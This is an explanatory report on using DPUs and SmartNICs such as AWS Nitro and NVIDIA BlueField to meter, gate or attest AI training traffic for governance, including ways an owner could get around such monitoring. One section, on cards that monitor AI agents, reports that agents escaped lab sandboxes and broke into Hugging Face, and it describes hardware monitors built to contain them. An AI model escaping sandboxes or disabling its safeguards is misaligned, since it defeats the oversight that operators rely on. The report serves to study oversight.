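# DPUs and SmartNICs as Enforcement Points on AI Cluster Traffic

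## Network cards in AI clusters and the parties who may distrust each other

A network interface card (NIC), or network card, connects a server to a network. The simplest cards do little more than convert data into packets and back. Over roughly the past decade, cloud companies and chip makers have built cards with their own processors, memory and firmware, which run separately from the server the card sits in (the host). Vendors sell these cards as SmartNICs or data processing units (DPUs). Cloud operators use them to isolate the software that runs the cloud from the customers who rent the machines.

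Clusters that train large AI models contain thousands of network cards, because a training run is spread over many servers that constantly exchange data. Some AI governance researchers ask whether these cards could also measure or restrict that exchange, and prove to an outsider which machines belong to a cluster. Rules on large training runs need some way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, and that domestic regulation needs verification too. The paper is concerned with computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months at a time, which depends on traffic between servers.

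### From one GPU to another

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. A large model needs more speed and memory than one GPU has, so engineers split the work among many GPUs and combine the partial results at every step. On NVIDIA hardware, a software library called NCCL usually handles this exchange. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains the library's code in enough detail to follow a single chunk of data from start to finish.

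If the destination is a GPU in the same server, the chunk usually doesn't pass through a network card, because NCCL prefers NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Such links form the scale-up network, which in newer machines extends beyond a single server. In a GB300 rack, according to Cisco, 18 switching chips join 72 GPUs into one memory domain. The scale-up network is also much faster than the network cards. According to Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, each Rubin GPU can transfer 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink and 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second through its network cards. In some servers with two main processors, however, NCCL sends data between GPUs out through one network card and back in through another, because the route between the processors is a bottleneck.

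A chunk for a GPU in another server or rack travels over the scale-out network. Driver software on the host first maps a region of GPU memory so that the network card can access it. This can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA's manual *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) advises programmers to keep the mapping and reuse it. The receiving side then sends a very short message with the address of a free buffer and the key that grants access to it. The sending GPU fills its own buffer, by default with up to 512 kibibytes in NCCL's mode for large messages, and posts a request to a queue in the host's memory. A thread on the host's processor monitors the queue and instructs the card to send the data, as *MCCL* (2026) also describes.

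The card now reads the chunk from GPU memory across PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects processors, GPUs, storage and cards inside a server. It splits the chunk into packets, addresses them and sends them over the cable to switches, which forward them. In the reference design in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, servers are in groups of 72, and each of a server's eight network ports is one switch away from the matching port on each of the other 71. Traffic between groups, or between ports that do not match, passes through a second layer of switches. A card in the receiving server takes in the packets and writes the data directly into the destination GPU's memory.

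Engineers call this kind of transfer remote direct memory access (RDMA). In conventional networking, data passes through the host's operating system, which copies it several times and uses processor time. With RDMA, the cards move data between the memories of two machines without the processors handling the payload. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) dates GPUDirect RDMA, which extended RDMA to GPU memory, to 2013. A further step in 2016 let the GPU, instead of the processor, trigger network operations that the host had prepared.

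RDMA makes it hard to monitor training with software on the host. The software can record that a transfer took place, but the contents bypass it. NCCL moves data directly between the GPU and the network card only if both are on the same PCIe switch. Otherwise, and for some very small messages, it stages the data in host memory. Either way, the data leaves the server through the network card.

### Networks and directions

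This traffic travels over either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand is a high-performance network with its own cards, cables and switches, and it supports RDMA natively. Ethernet is the general standard in data centres, and it carries RDMA through an add-on called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). The current version of RoCE wraps each message in ordinary internet packets, which makes the traffic easier to observe. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Life of a Token* that standard tools can often capture and analyse RoCE packets, whereas PCIe and NVLink are hard to inspect without specialised hardware.

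Network engineers also sort traffic by direction. North-south traffic runs between a data centre and the outside world, while east-west traffic runs between machines inside it. According to NVIDIA, Ethernet developed mainly around north-south traffic, but GPUs constantly synchronise, which produces intense east-west traffic, often with many systems sending at once.

Sources disagree on whether storage traffic is east-west or north-south. By the plain definition, traffic between a server and a storage system in the same building is east-west, and *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) classifies it that way. Avesani and colleagues and NVIDIA classify it as north-south, because it shares a network with management traffic and stays off the network that joins the GPUs. Either label can therefore include the loading of an entire training dataset in one document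 and exclude it in another.

### Four kinds of card

The names for the cards are also inconsistent, according to *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025). The survey borrows a classification from the trade publication ServeTheHome, which starts from how much of the card its user can program.

An ordinary network card has fixed functions, such as computing checksums. At about 100 gigabits per second and above, it needs much more built-in circuitry because the host's processor would otherwise struggle to keep up. A SmartNIC adds a programmable pipeline, so whoever controls the card can decide which packets to count, rewrite, redirect or drop. In *What Is a SmartNIC?*, on NVIDIA's blog, Deierling emphasizes the work that such a card takes off the server's main processors.

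A DPU is a SmartNIC with its own general-purpose processor cores, memory and operating system. The survey treats it as a separate network endpoint and hardly as part of the host. Intel calls its version an infrastructure processing unit (IPU). NVIDIA's BlueField-4, for example, combines a 64-core processor and a ConnectX-9 network chip in one package, according to Aubrey.

In most DPUs, the onboard cores sit beside the main path, an arrangement called an off-path design, so they do not necessarily handle every packet. The network part of the card sorts packets by rule, sending some to the cores and the others directly to the host. Each detour through the cores adds delay. Deierling argues in *What Is a DPU?* that the embedded processor should set up connections and deal with exceptions, "nothing more", and that dedicated circuits should do the rest. A monitoring program that runs on a DPU's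 operating system may therefore have access to far less traffic than the card carries.

SuperNIC is NVIDIA's name for a card made for fast traffic between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *What Is a SuperNIC?*, a system has one for each GPU, up to eight, and each needs less computing power and electricity than a DPU. A SuperNIC is still programmable to a degree. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes a chip that combines a PCIe switch, a programmable packet processor, and 16 small cores that run the algorithms for managing network traffic.

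It matters a great deal which of these cards a proposal would use. In NVIDIA's current reference design, the SuperNICs carry the traffic between GPUs, and the DPU connects the server to storage and management. The DPU has the more complete computer and the more developed security functions.

### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

A card can be relied on to enforce rules only if someone knows what firmware it runs. A root of trust is the small part of a chip on which all its other security checks depend, typically unchangeable start-up code and keys that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. Nothing else on the card checks the root of trust, so a flaw in it undermines every check that depends on it.

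Secure boot checks the card's software at power-on. The start-up code verifies the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware verifies the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature does not match, the card stops loading. A completed secure boot shows that the holder of the signing key approved the firmware, but the firmware could still be malicious or contain bugs.

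Attestation lets a remote party, the verifier, check what firmware the card has loaded. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The card takes a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of its firmware and signs it, along with the number, using a private key that should never leave the chip. A certificate, usually from the vendor, ties that key to a genuine card, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with those of known firmware. This shows that a genuine card loaded a particular program. It does not by itself show where the card is or rule out a second cable that bypasses it.

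### Who holds the hardware and the keys

At least five parties have a stake in such a card.

| Party | What it holds | Protection it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant: rents machines | Its own software and data, no hardware | From other tenants, and often from the operator |
| Operator: runs the data centre | Administrative passwords and keys for hosts, cards and switches | From tenants who try to reach the control plane, the software that manages the machines |
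| Owner: bought the equipment | Physical possession of servers and cards | From theft of models and data, including by an inspector |
| Card vendor: designs the card | As a rule, the keys that sign firmware and certify each card | From counterfeits and altered firmware |
| Verifier: checks from outside | Nothing on site, unless an agreement provides for it | From an owner who conceals or misreports what the cluster does |

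One company often fills several of these roles. A cloud provider is usually both owner and operator, and an AI company that trains on its own cluster is in effect also the tenant.

In the cloud, the operator controls the card, and the suspected party is the tenant, who has no physical access to it. In governance, the suspected party is the owner, who can open the server, move the cables or remove the card. nacicankaya calls the owner the prover, since it has to show how it uses its cluster, and assumes that the prover and the verifier distrust each other. The prover might route traffic around the monitoring device, forge or delay its records, or tamper with the device itself. The verifier might misuse the same device to extract model weights or private data. The vendor's position is also difficult, because both sides would depend on its keys and it is subject to the laws of a particular country.

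### Three jobs for a governance card

"Governance on the network card" can mean three different jobs, and they make different demands on the hardware.

Metering means recording how many bytes left a server, when, and for which destination, without stopping the traffic. The card has to count correctly at full speed, and someone has to protect the records from the owner. If a meter fails, the evidence has a gap but training continues.

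Gating means allowing, slowing or blocking traffic according to a policy, for instance by letting a card exchange data only with other cards on a list. To do this, the card has to act on packets in transit, and a fault can halt a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs. Gating also lets one party stop another's work. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

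Attesting cluster membership means producing signed evidence of which machines are connected to one another. This requires sound keys and an accurate picture of the wiring, but the card need not examine the contents of the traffic. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of known data centres into two questions, and the evidence would be relevant to both: whether a cluster's declared uses are what the owner says they are, and whether there are any undeclared uses.

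There are four views on giving network cards these jobs. Cloud operators and card vendors see the card as a checkpoint that protects the infrastructure from tenants and is controlled by whoever runs the data centre. Some governance researchers would use the card to meter or restrict training traffic on behalf of an outsider. Others, including nacicankaya, prefer separate taps, which copy the traffic on a link to an observer and can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. Critics oppose building in any hardware control that outsiders can operate, arguing that thieves and hostile governments could end up operating it too.

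## The operators' view: how AWS Nitro isolates tenants

Cloud operators already depend on cards that enforce rules against the servers they sit in. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out whole servers and shares of servers, both called instances, through its EC2 service. In *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS (2024) states that Nitro underlies every EC2 instance launched since the beginning of 2018. Nitro consists of AWS's own cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines.

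AWS is a demanding setting for a card. Its tenants are strangers to it and to each other, and some rent a whole server with no AWS software on its main processors. Such a tenant can run any operating system and any attack tool. The cards must still keep the tenant out of other customers' networks and the systems that run the cloud, without slowing customers' traffic. AWS can also update a card's firmware while customers' work continues. An operator can cite all this as evidence for the basic idea behind a governance card, which is that the software on a host cannot override the card.

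According to Amazon, all EC2 instances with NVIDIA GPUs or Trainium chips (Amazon's own AI accelerators) use Nitro. They connect through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's interface for fast traffic between servers. AWS introduced Nitro v7, the seventh generation of the Nitro card, on 1 December 2026. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it supports up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the sixth generation, and provides EFA in the P7 UltraServers. These machines, which use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, went on general sale the same day (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*). In a cluster of these machines, the Nitro card handles the scale-out traffic, while NVLink traffic inside a rack bypasses it.

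### The parts of a Nitro server

In older clouds, the hypervisor on the main processors also ran the networking, the storage and the management software. A tenant who broke into the hypervisor could reach all of them. AWS moved nearly all of this work onto its Nitro cards. As AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains, each server now has two separate domains. Customers' work runs on the main board. The Nitro cards are self-contained computers in the same enclosure, with AWS-designed chips, and they run everything that connects the server to the outside world. The two domains share a power supply and a PCIe connection.

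The most important card is the Nitro Controller, which is the root of trust for the whole server and starts through secure boot. An encrypted drive attached to the Controller holds the firmware for the rest of the server. If secure boot detects a change, booting stops before the data it needs can be decrypted, and AWS takes the server out of service.

The Controller is also the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane. It authenticates and logs every command, and checks that the sender has permission. AWS has proved mathematically that the code for reading these commands has no memory-safety errors, a common source of break-ins.

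Other cards handle traffic for network storage, local drives and the virtual private cloud (VPC), the private network that AWS creates in software for each customer. The VPC card looks to the host like an ordinary network device. Recent versions also encrypt all VPC traffic between servers with compatible cards. The keys exist unencrypted only in the card's own memory, which neither the customer's software nor AWS's operators can read.

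The Nitro Security Chip extends the Controller's reach to the main board. It sits on the slow management buses that lead to the board's firmware chips, and between the main processor and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer through which operators manage a server remotely. It also controls the reset pins of the main processor and the BMC.

The hypervisor's remaining jobs are to start and stop virtual machines and to assign them memory, processor cores, and devices. It has no networking stack, command shell, or general-purpose file system. Because so little depends on it, AWS can leave it out and rent customers bare-metal instances, servers whose main processors run only the customer's software.

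### What a tenant with full control of the host can do

Suppose a tenant rents a bare-metal instance and tries to reach another customer's network. The tenant controls the main processors, but the host's only network connection is through the device that the VPC card presents. The tenant can forge an address on a packet and send it to that device, but the card determines where the packet goes from AWS's configuration of the virtual networks, not from anything on the host. In its description of the components, AWS places this control on the card but does not describe the check on each packet.

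The tenant might try to change the configuration instead, but that would require a valid command from the control plane, and the Controller rejects commands that fail authentication. Intercepting another customer's packets would not help much either when the cards encrypt them, because the host has no access to the keys.

The tenant could also attack the cards directly over PCIe. AWS defends against this by keeping normal behaviour so simple that an attack stands out. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a Controller that never opens a connection on the control-plane network. The control plane has to request even logs and performance figures from it. If an intruder took over a card and tried to connect outwards, the attempt would break this pattern and AWS's systems would raise an alarm. AWS considers it "highly likely" that they would detect and block such an attempt, but this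 is AWS's own judgement, unsupported by a published detection rate.

An attacker could also try to alter the server's firmware so that malicious code remains for the next customer. In many clouds the hypervisor prevents this, but a bare-metal server has no hypervisor. Instead, the Security Chip intercepts and blocks any attempt by the main processor to write to a firmware chip. After a reset, it also keeps the main processors and the BMC from starting until the Controller has verified their firmware, so firmware altered some other way would still be checked before it runs.

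A tenant attacking from an ordinary virtual machine would first have to break out through the hypervisor. In 2026 AWS strengthened that barrier on servers with Graviton5, its own general-purpose processor. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the new component is the only part of the hypervisor that can access a virtual machine's memory, and AWS has proved mathematically that it keeps virtual machines apart. The proofs run to 330,000 lines, according to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026). They cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Because the proofs concern the hypervisor, they provide no evidence about the network card, on which a scheme for metering traffic would depend.

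### AWS's own staff

AWS also says that no person or system, including its own employees, can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of an instance, or read customer data on encrypted storage. For maintenance, even the most senior operators have only a limited set of commands. These commands give no access to customer data, and AWS logs and audits their use.

Because of this restriction, engineers cannot examine a server on which a rare fault has occurred. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. The restriction is an encouraging precedent for governance, since an operator has accepted a permanent inconvenience to limit what its staff can do.

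### What outsiders have reviewed

The main public review is from NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, examines seven claims. According to four of them, employees cannot log in to hosts, management commands cannot reach customer content, the system logs every use of those commands, and hosts run only tested and signed software. The reviewers concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. In the English wording that AWS quotes, they "found no gaps in the Nitro System" that would compromise them.

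Redford and Kuan also explain how the design limits what a dishonest insider can do. An operator needs a short-lived token that is valid only for particular resources, and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect in a given period. They compare the likely damage from a malicious insider to that of a small hardware failure.

The review, however, covered only the management commands, the people who can use them, and how AWS develops and deploys the software behind them. It excluded the Nitro cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and physical security. The reviewers interviewed senior engineers, watched demonstrations by screen sharing and read internal documents, which they could view only on an AWS system. They ran no hands-on tests and state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches its design. Wilson's slides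 present the review as affirming all of Nitro's security claims. That is accurate for the seven claims on the list, at the level of design, and it is weak evidence of how well a card would withstand an attack.

Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs, but this again concerns the hypervisor.

### What customers can verify for themselves

Since September 2025, customers have been able to check part of the system directly through EC2 instance attestation (AWS, 2025). A customer builds a machine image, the package of software from which an instance starts, and obtains a cryptographic measurement of its contents. When an instance starts, a component called NitroTPM records measurements of the software the instance loads. The hypervisor then signs a document containing these measurements, the time and a certificate. If the two sets of measurements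 match, the customer knows the instance is running the intended software. AWS's key management service can make the same comparison and withhold a decryption key from an instance that fails it.

A customer can use this to lock out its own administrators and then prove it has done so. In November 2026 AWS added a related feature for containers (small packaged applications). InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the feature's confidential mode also releases keys only after attestation. These sandboxes cannot give a container direct access to a GPU, so they are unsuitable for training large models.

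The signed document contains very little information about AWS's own code. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, two registers in the document generally hold measurements of the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps both at constant values so that it can update this code safely. A customer can therefore confirm what it installed, but not which version of AWS's boot code started the machine. An outside verifier of an AI cluster would instead need evidence about the operator's firmware and wiring, signed by someone other than the operator.

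### Protection from tenants and protection from the owner

Nitro gives different parties different kinds of protection.

| What Nitro protects | From whom | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant's machines and traffic | Other tenants | The VPC card, encryption and, on shared servers, the hypervisor |
| AWS's control plane and the server's firmware | Any tenant, even one with a whole server | The Nitro Controller and the Security Chip |
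| Customers' data | Individual AWS employees | No login, limited and logged commands, signed software |
| Customers' data | AWS as a company | Contract terms, with no technical barrier |

The last row matters most for governance. AWS designs the cards, installs them, signs their firmware and updates them. If its management decided to change what the cards record or block, or a government ordered it to, AWS could sign new firmware and the cards would accept it. Internal reviews and quotas make this hard for a lone employee, but the company sets those rules and can change them. Redford and Kuan state that they give no assurance about later changes to the system or to AWS's policy, whether voluntary or compelled. Wilson notes that AWS has written its limits on operator access into its service terms, which gives customers a legal claim if AWS breaks them. An outside inspector would still be relying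 on AWS's word about what the cards do.

The other large clouds have built comparable systems in which, as at AWS, the cloud company controls the card. Microsoft's Azure Boost moves networking and storage work from the host to hardware Microsoft designed. Google's Titanium does the same, and Google developed one of its network cards jointly with Intel. Oracle runs its customers' virtual networks on SmartNICs outside the host, so that a customer with a bare-metal server cannot alter them.

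AWS sometimes places its equipment in customers' buildings. It has long offered Outposts servers for this purpose, and Amazon (2025) announced a version for AI, AWS AI Factories. The customer then has physical access to hardware that AWS controls, which is closer to the position of an inspector who relies on a card in someone else's data centre. On Outposts, AWS adds a separate security key to protect the encrypted drive. NCC Group's review did not assess whether Nitro would withstand an attacker with physical access.

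How useful Nitro would be for governance therefore depends on who is training the model. When an AI company rents its cluster from AWS, the cards already sit between its servers and the network. A regulator that trusted AWS could ask it to meter or limit that company's traffic. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries within one country, but doubt that any such intermediary exists for an international agreement, since there may be no organisation that every state would trust with a detailed view of its AI programme. The arrangement also fails when the cloud company trains its own models, because the company under inspection then controls the cards.

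## The vendors' view: BlueField, Intel IPU and AMD Pensando as security checkpoints

AWS keeps its Nitro cards for its own servers, but other operators can buy comparable cards from NVIDIA (BlueField), Intel (IPU) and AMD (Pensando). Like AWS, these vendors assume that an operator can't trust the host. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA told a chip-design conference in August that the DPU is a server in front of the server. Depending on how the buyer configures the card, the checkpoint can be fully on, partly open or switched off.

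### Two generations of BlueField

BlueField-3 became generally available in 2023, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*. NVIDIA planned to release BlueField-4 in "early availability" during 2026 as part of the Vera Rubin generation of AI servers.

| | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 400 gigabits per second | 800 gigabits per second |
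| General-purpose cores | 16 Arm cores | 64 Arm cores |
| Memory | Usually 32 gigabytes | Up to 128 gigabytes |
| Small programmable cores for packet work | 16 | 16 |
| Built-in network chip | ConnectX-7 | ConnectX-9 |

Both cards also have dedicated circuits for jobs that would overwhelm the cores. On BlueField-4, these circuits encrypt traffic, apply firewall rules, track open connections and handle storage protocols at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA also says the new cores have six times the computing power of BlueField-3. The cores run at a low 1.7 gigahertz, which ServeTheHome suspects is meant to save power.

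According to a footnote, the long feature list in NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet describes what the hardware can do, and the software release notes cover the features buyers can use.

### Three modes, and who can switch between them

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card. In NIC mode, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the card works like an ordinary network card. It uses less power, performs better and takes up less of the host's memory. BlueField-3 cards that NVIDIA sells as SuperNICs ship in this mode, so a cluster can have BlueField hardware on its GPU network without running a security checkpoint there.

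Cards that NVIDIA sells as DPUs arrive in DPU mode, in which the Arm cores control the host's networking. When the server starts, the host has no network access until a virtual switch running on those cores loads its default rules. The host's network driver also cannot load until the card has finished configuring itself. After that, the first packet of each new connection can go to the cores, which write a rule for that connection into the card's switching circuits. Later packets follow the rule and bypass the cores. A program on the cores could therefore list every connection the host opens, but it would need the hardware counters to count the bytes.

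NVIDIA nevertheless classifies DPU mode as "host-trusted". The host's administrator can still update the card's firmware. Unless the operator has locked the option, the administrator can also switch the card to NIC mode with one command and a restart, which removes the checkpoint.

Zero Trust mode closes those routes by adding restrictions on the host to DPU mode. The operator can apply these restrictions individually. They stop the host from taking ownership of the network port, reading the hardware counters, tracing the card's activity, writing new firmware, and using RShim, a direct channel from the host to the card's cores. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for BlueField-3, treats the host as untrusted. Administrators reach the card through its own management controller on a separate network, and the card appears to the host as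 a standard network card.

The host cannot switch Zero Trust mode on or off, but anyone with administrator rights on the card's own operating system can do either with a single command. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether the management controller can too. A table indicates that it cannot, but a list further down includes the commands for doing it. An operator cannot switch directly from Zero Trust to NIC mode, which disables the card's cores, and must first return to DPU mode and reset the system.

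This division of power makes sense for a cloud company that doesn't trust its tenants. But in a governance scheme, the cluster's owner would normally also have administrator rights on the cards. The owner could lift the restrictions, change the card's behaviour and then restore the restrictions, and the mode would look the same as before.

### What a card can prove about itself

An outsider could check some of this through attestation, for which BlueField-3 uses two industry standards. With DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a chip creates keys and certificates at start-up from hashes of its own firmware and a secret fixed in the hardware. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) defines the messages another device uses to request those certificates and a signed set of measurements.

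NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates. Three come with the firmware image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory when it manufactures the card. The card generates the last two each time it starts and keeps them in volatile memory. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first firmware that an update could change. The sixth contains a hash of the firmware now running, and its private key signs the measurements. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for the card that carries traffic between GPUs in the newest servers.

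NVIDIA vouches for the devices and publishes their expected hashes in a standard file format. Others can build their own verification software on top of this, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Version 5.0 of that documentation covers BlueField-3, three generations of ConnectX and the newest NVLink switch chip, but not BlueField-4, although the BlueField-4 datasheet includes SPDM attestation.

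A verifier would also have to check measurements from two roots of trust on a BlueField card. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, one holds the measurements of the Arm cores and the network chip, and the other holds those of the card's management controller. A verifier that checked only the first could miss altered firmware on the controller, which administrators use to run the card.

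The cards' signed identities are the closest thing the vendors sell to what a governance scheme needs for attesting cluster membership. An inspector with a list of cards could request a signed identity from each one without looking at any traffic. The cards also have spare slots for customer certificates, and an inspectorate might use one for its own certificate.

However, the certificates prove less than a regulator might assume. Their hashes cover the hardware configuration and firmware, but not the network rules, which the operator loads later and can change at any time. A card with genuine, unmodified firmware could therefore pass the check while its rules let all traffic through. The operator can also choose the operating system for the card's cores. *Run Red Hat Enterprise Linux CoreOS on NVIDIA BlueField DPUs* (Tsoiref, 2026) explains how to install Red Hat's on a BlueField-3.

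### Astra and the GPU network

For most of BlueField's history, a DPU in an AI server controlled only the north-south traffic. Software on the host configured the SuperNICs that link the GPUs. On a bare-metal server the tenant controls that software, so a cloud operator could isolate a tenant on the north-south network but not on the GPU network.

An operator could close the gap by putting a full DPU on every GPU link. NVIDIA estimates that this would use four times as much power as its own solution, because each link would need a separate processor, memory and management connection.

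NVIDIA announced its own solution, BlueField Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture), at the CES trade show in January 2026. In each compute tray of a Vera Rubin rack, dedicated links connect one BlueField-4 to all the ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. The operator sends a policy to the BlueField-4 through a management port that is separate from the data network. Software on the DPU turns the policy into rules and installs them in the SuperNICs, which apply them to packets at full speed and send telemetry back. The tenant can move data through the SuperNICs but cannot access their settings.

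A tray has four east-west paths of 1.6 terabits per second each and one north-south path of 0.8, for a total of 7.2. A DPU that controlled only its own north-south port would cover a ninth of that bandwidth. With Astra, the operator can apply one set of rules to all five paths, for instance to confine a customer's GPUs to a private network.

The GPU traffic still doesn't pass through the DPU, which couldn't handle all of it. A tray can send 7.2 terabits (900 gigabytes) per second, more than three times the 275 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth that ServeTheHome reports for the BlueField-4. Monitoring software on the DPU therefore depends on what the SuperNICs count and report. That could be enough for metering, or for a rule about which machines may exchange data, but it isn't enough to inspect all the contents closely.

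NVIDIA writes that with Astra "the DPU controls all network I/O" of a compute node. This is true of Ethernet and InfiniBand traffic, but not of NVLink traffic.

Not every Vera Rubin system has Astra, either. The datasheet restricts it to "select" platforms, and a Nitro card carries the scale-out traffic in the machines AWS rents out. NVIDIA did demonstrate Astra live on a Vera Rubin system at the August conference, where a BlueField-4 displayed all the ConnectX-9 cards and the traffic crossing them.

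### Cards that monitor AI agents

In 2026 NVIDIA found a new use for the same hardware in restraining AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents had broken out of test environments at several leading labs. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An agent that can take over a host can also disable the safeguards that run on it, so NVIDIA concluded that part of the safeguard should run on the DPU.

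*AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) describes three NVIDIA announcements. In August, NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, its name for the combination of BlueField-4, the DOCA software that programs it, and NVIDIA's Ethernet switches, which together manage access, storage and security around the GPUs. In September it launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, and in October a reference architecture, a blueprint that equipment makers and customers can follow.

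The Open Agent Safety Platform consists of OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes on the server's main processor and limits what each agent may do. Sentry runs on separate hardware, a BlueField-4, and NVIDIA (2026) says it tracks the agents and enforces the limits from there.

The agents run on servers with NVIDIA's Vera processors, while the AI model that directs them runs elsewhere. Sentry relies on the BlueField-4 sitting on the only path between the two, so every request from an agent to its model reaches Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower. According to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post (2026), the gateway decrypts the requests and compares them with rules written for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Sentry can then cut off an agent that crosses its limits, without relying on the agent to report its own behaviour.

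A second component, DOCA Argus, reads selected parts of the host's memory from the card. According to the BlueField-3 deployment guide, it can report each new process, the hashes of running programs and the libraries they load, and connections that give an outsider control of the machine, with their addresses and the number of bytes sent. It needs no configuration or cooperation on the host. With Argus, the card can therefore identify the software behind the traffic as well as inspect the traffic itself. An inspector might want that information, but an owner who fears espionage would have good reason to refuse access to it.

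| Product | What it checks | Where it runs | Who sets the policy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | Programs and connections on the host | BlueField-3 or BlueField-4 | The operator | Available to download for BlueField-3 |
| Astra | Which machines may exchange traffic | BlueField-4 and ConnectX-9 | The operator | Demonstrated in August, on select Rubin platforms |
| Scale-In | Access, storage and tenant traffic | BlueField-4 and Ethernet switches | The operator | Announced in August, without a delivery date or named customers |
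| OpenShell | What an agent does in its sandbox | The host's main processor | Whoever runs the agents | Available on GitHub |
| Sentry | Agents' requests and the state of their host | BlueField-4 | Whoever runs the agents or their servers | Announced in September, for BlueField-4 systems |

Sentry's gateway handles requests from an agent to a model, which it can decrypt and judge one at a time. That doesn't show it could do the same with training traffic, which consists of RDMA transfers between GPUs at several terabits per second from each tray. Of the products in the table, only Astra deals directly with that traffic, and it controls who may communicate with whom.

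### Intel's IPU and AMD's Pensando

Intel developed its first chip of this kind, the E2000, with Google. It runs at 200 gigabits per second and has 16 Arm cores. Operators program its packet pipeline in P4, a language for specifying which parts of a packet the hardware should read and what it should do with each match. The chip also separates two jobs that many designs combine. A small processor complex starts and manages the card, while the Arm cores run the operator's services. A similar split might be useful in a governance scheme, with the verifier's functions in a part of the card that the operator's software cannot change. In August 2025, Intel presented a successor, the E2200, which has 24 cores and runs at 400 gigabits per second.

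AMD entered the market in 2022 by buying the start-up Pensando. Its cards also use P4, but they run the P4 program on many small processors instead of fixed circuits, which makes the pipeline unusually flexible. The host uses the card as an ordinary network device, while the operator manages it separately.

In October 2024 AMD announced two products that divide the work much as NVIDIA does. Salina, a 400-gigabit DPU with 16 Arm cores, is for the front-end network. Pollara, a programmable card that lacks the general-purpose computer of a full DPU, is for the network between GPUs. AMD later announced Vulcano, an 800-gigabit card for GPU traffic, for its 2026 generation of AI racks. An AMD cluster built this way has its most capable checkpoint on the front-end network and a simpler card on the links that carry training traffic. Astra addresses the same gap in NVIDIA's systems. Cisco has also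 built Pensando DPUs into switches, so one switch can apply policy to many servers.

### How much of this is tested

The performance and security figures for BlueField-4 are NVIDIA's own. ServeTheHome reported them from a conference presentation and did not test the card. One slide showed measured bandwidth staying close to the ideal as the number of network cards grew, even with encrypted traffic. This is encouraging evidence about speed, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could get past the rules.

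The best-known claim about Sentry, that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, also comes from NVIDIA, as Slashdot's *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026) makes clear. Zero Trust mode and Argus have somewhat firmer support. NVIDIA's guide gives the software versions, settings and commands for installing them, so an operator can repeat the set-up. However, its example covers only one server with one BlueField-3 and doesn't include an attempted break-in.

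NVIDIA's software in general warrants some caution. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, points out that the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit in 2025. The flaw let a program escape from its container. The toolkit runs on hosts, so the flaw is not evidence of a weakness in BlueField. But NVIDIA's code is in so many AI clusters that one serious bug in a card's firmware could undermine a monitoring scheme everywhere at once.

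### What a verifier could use

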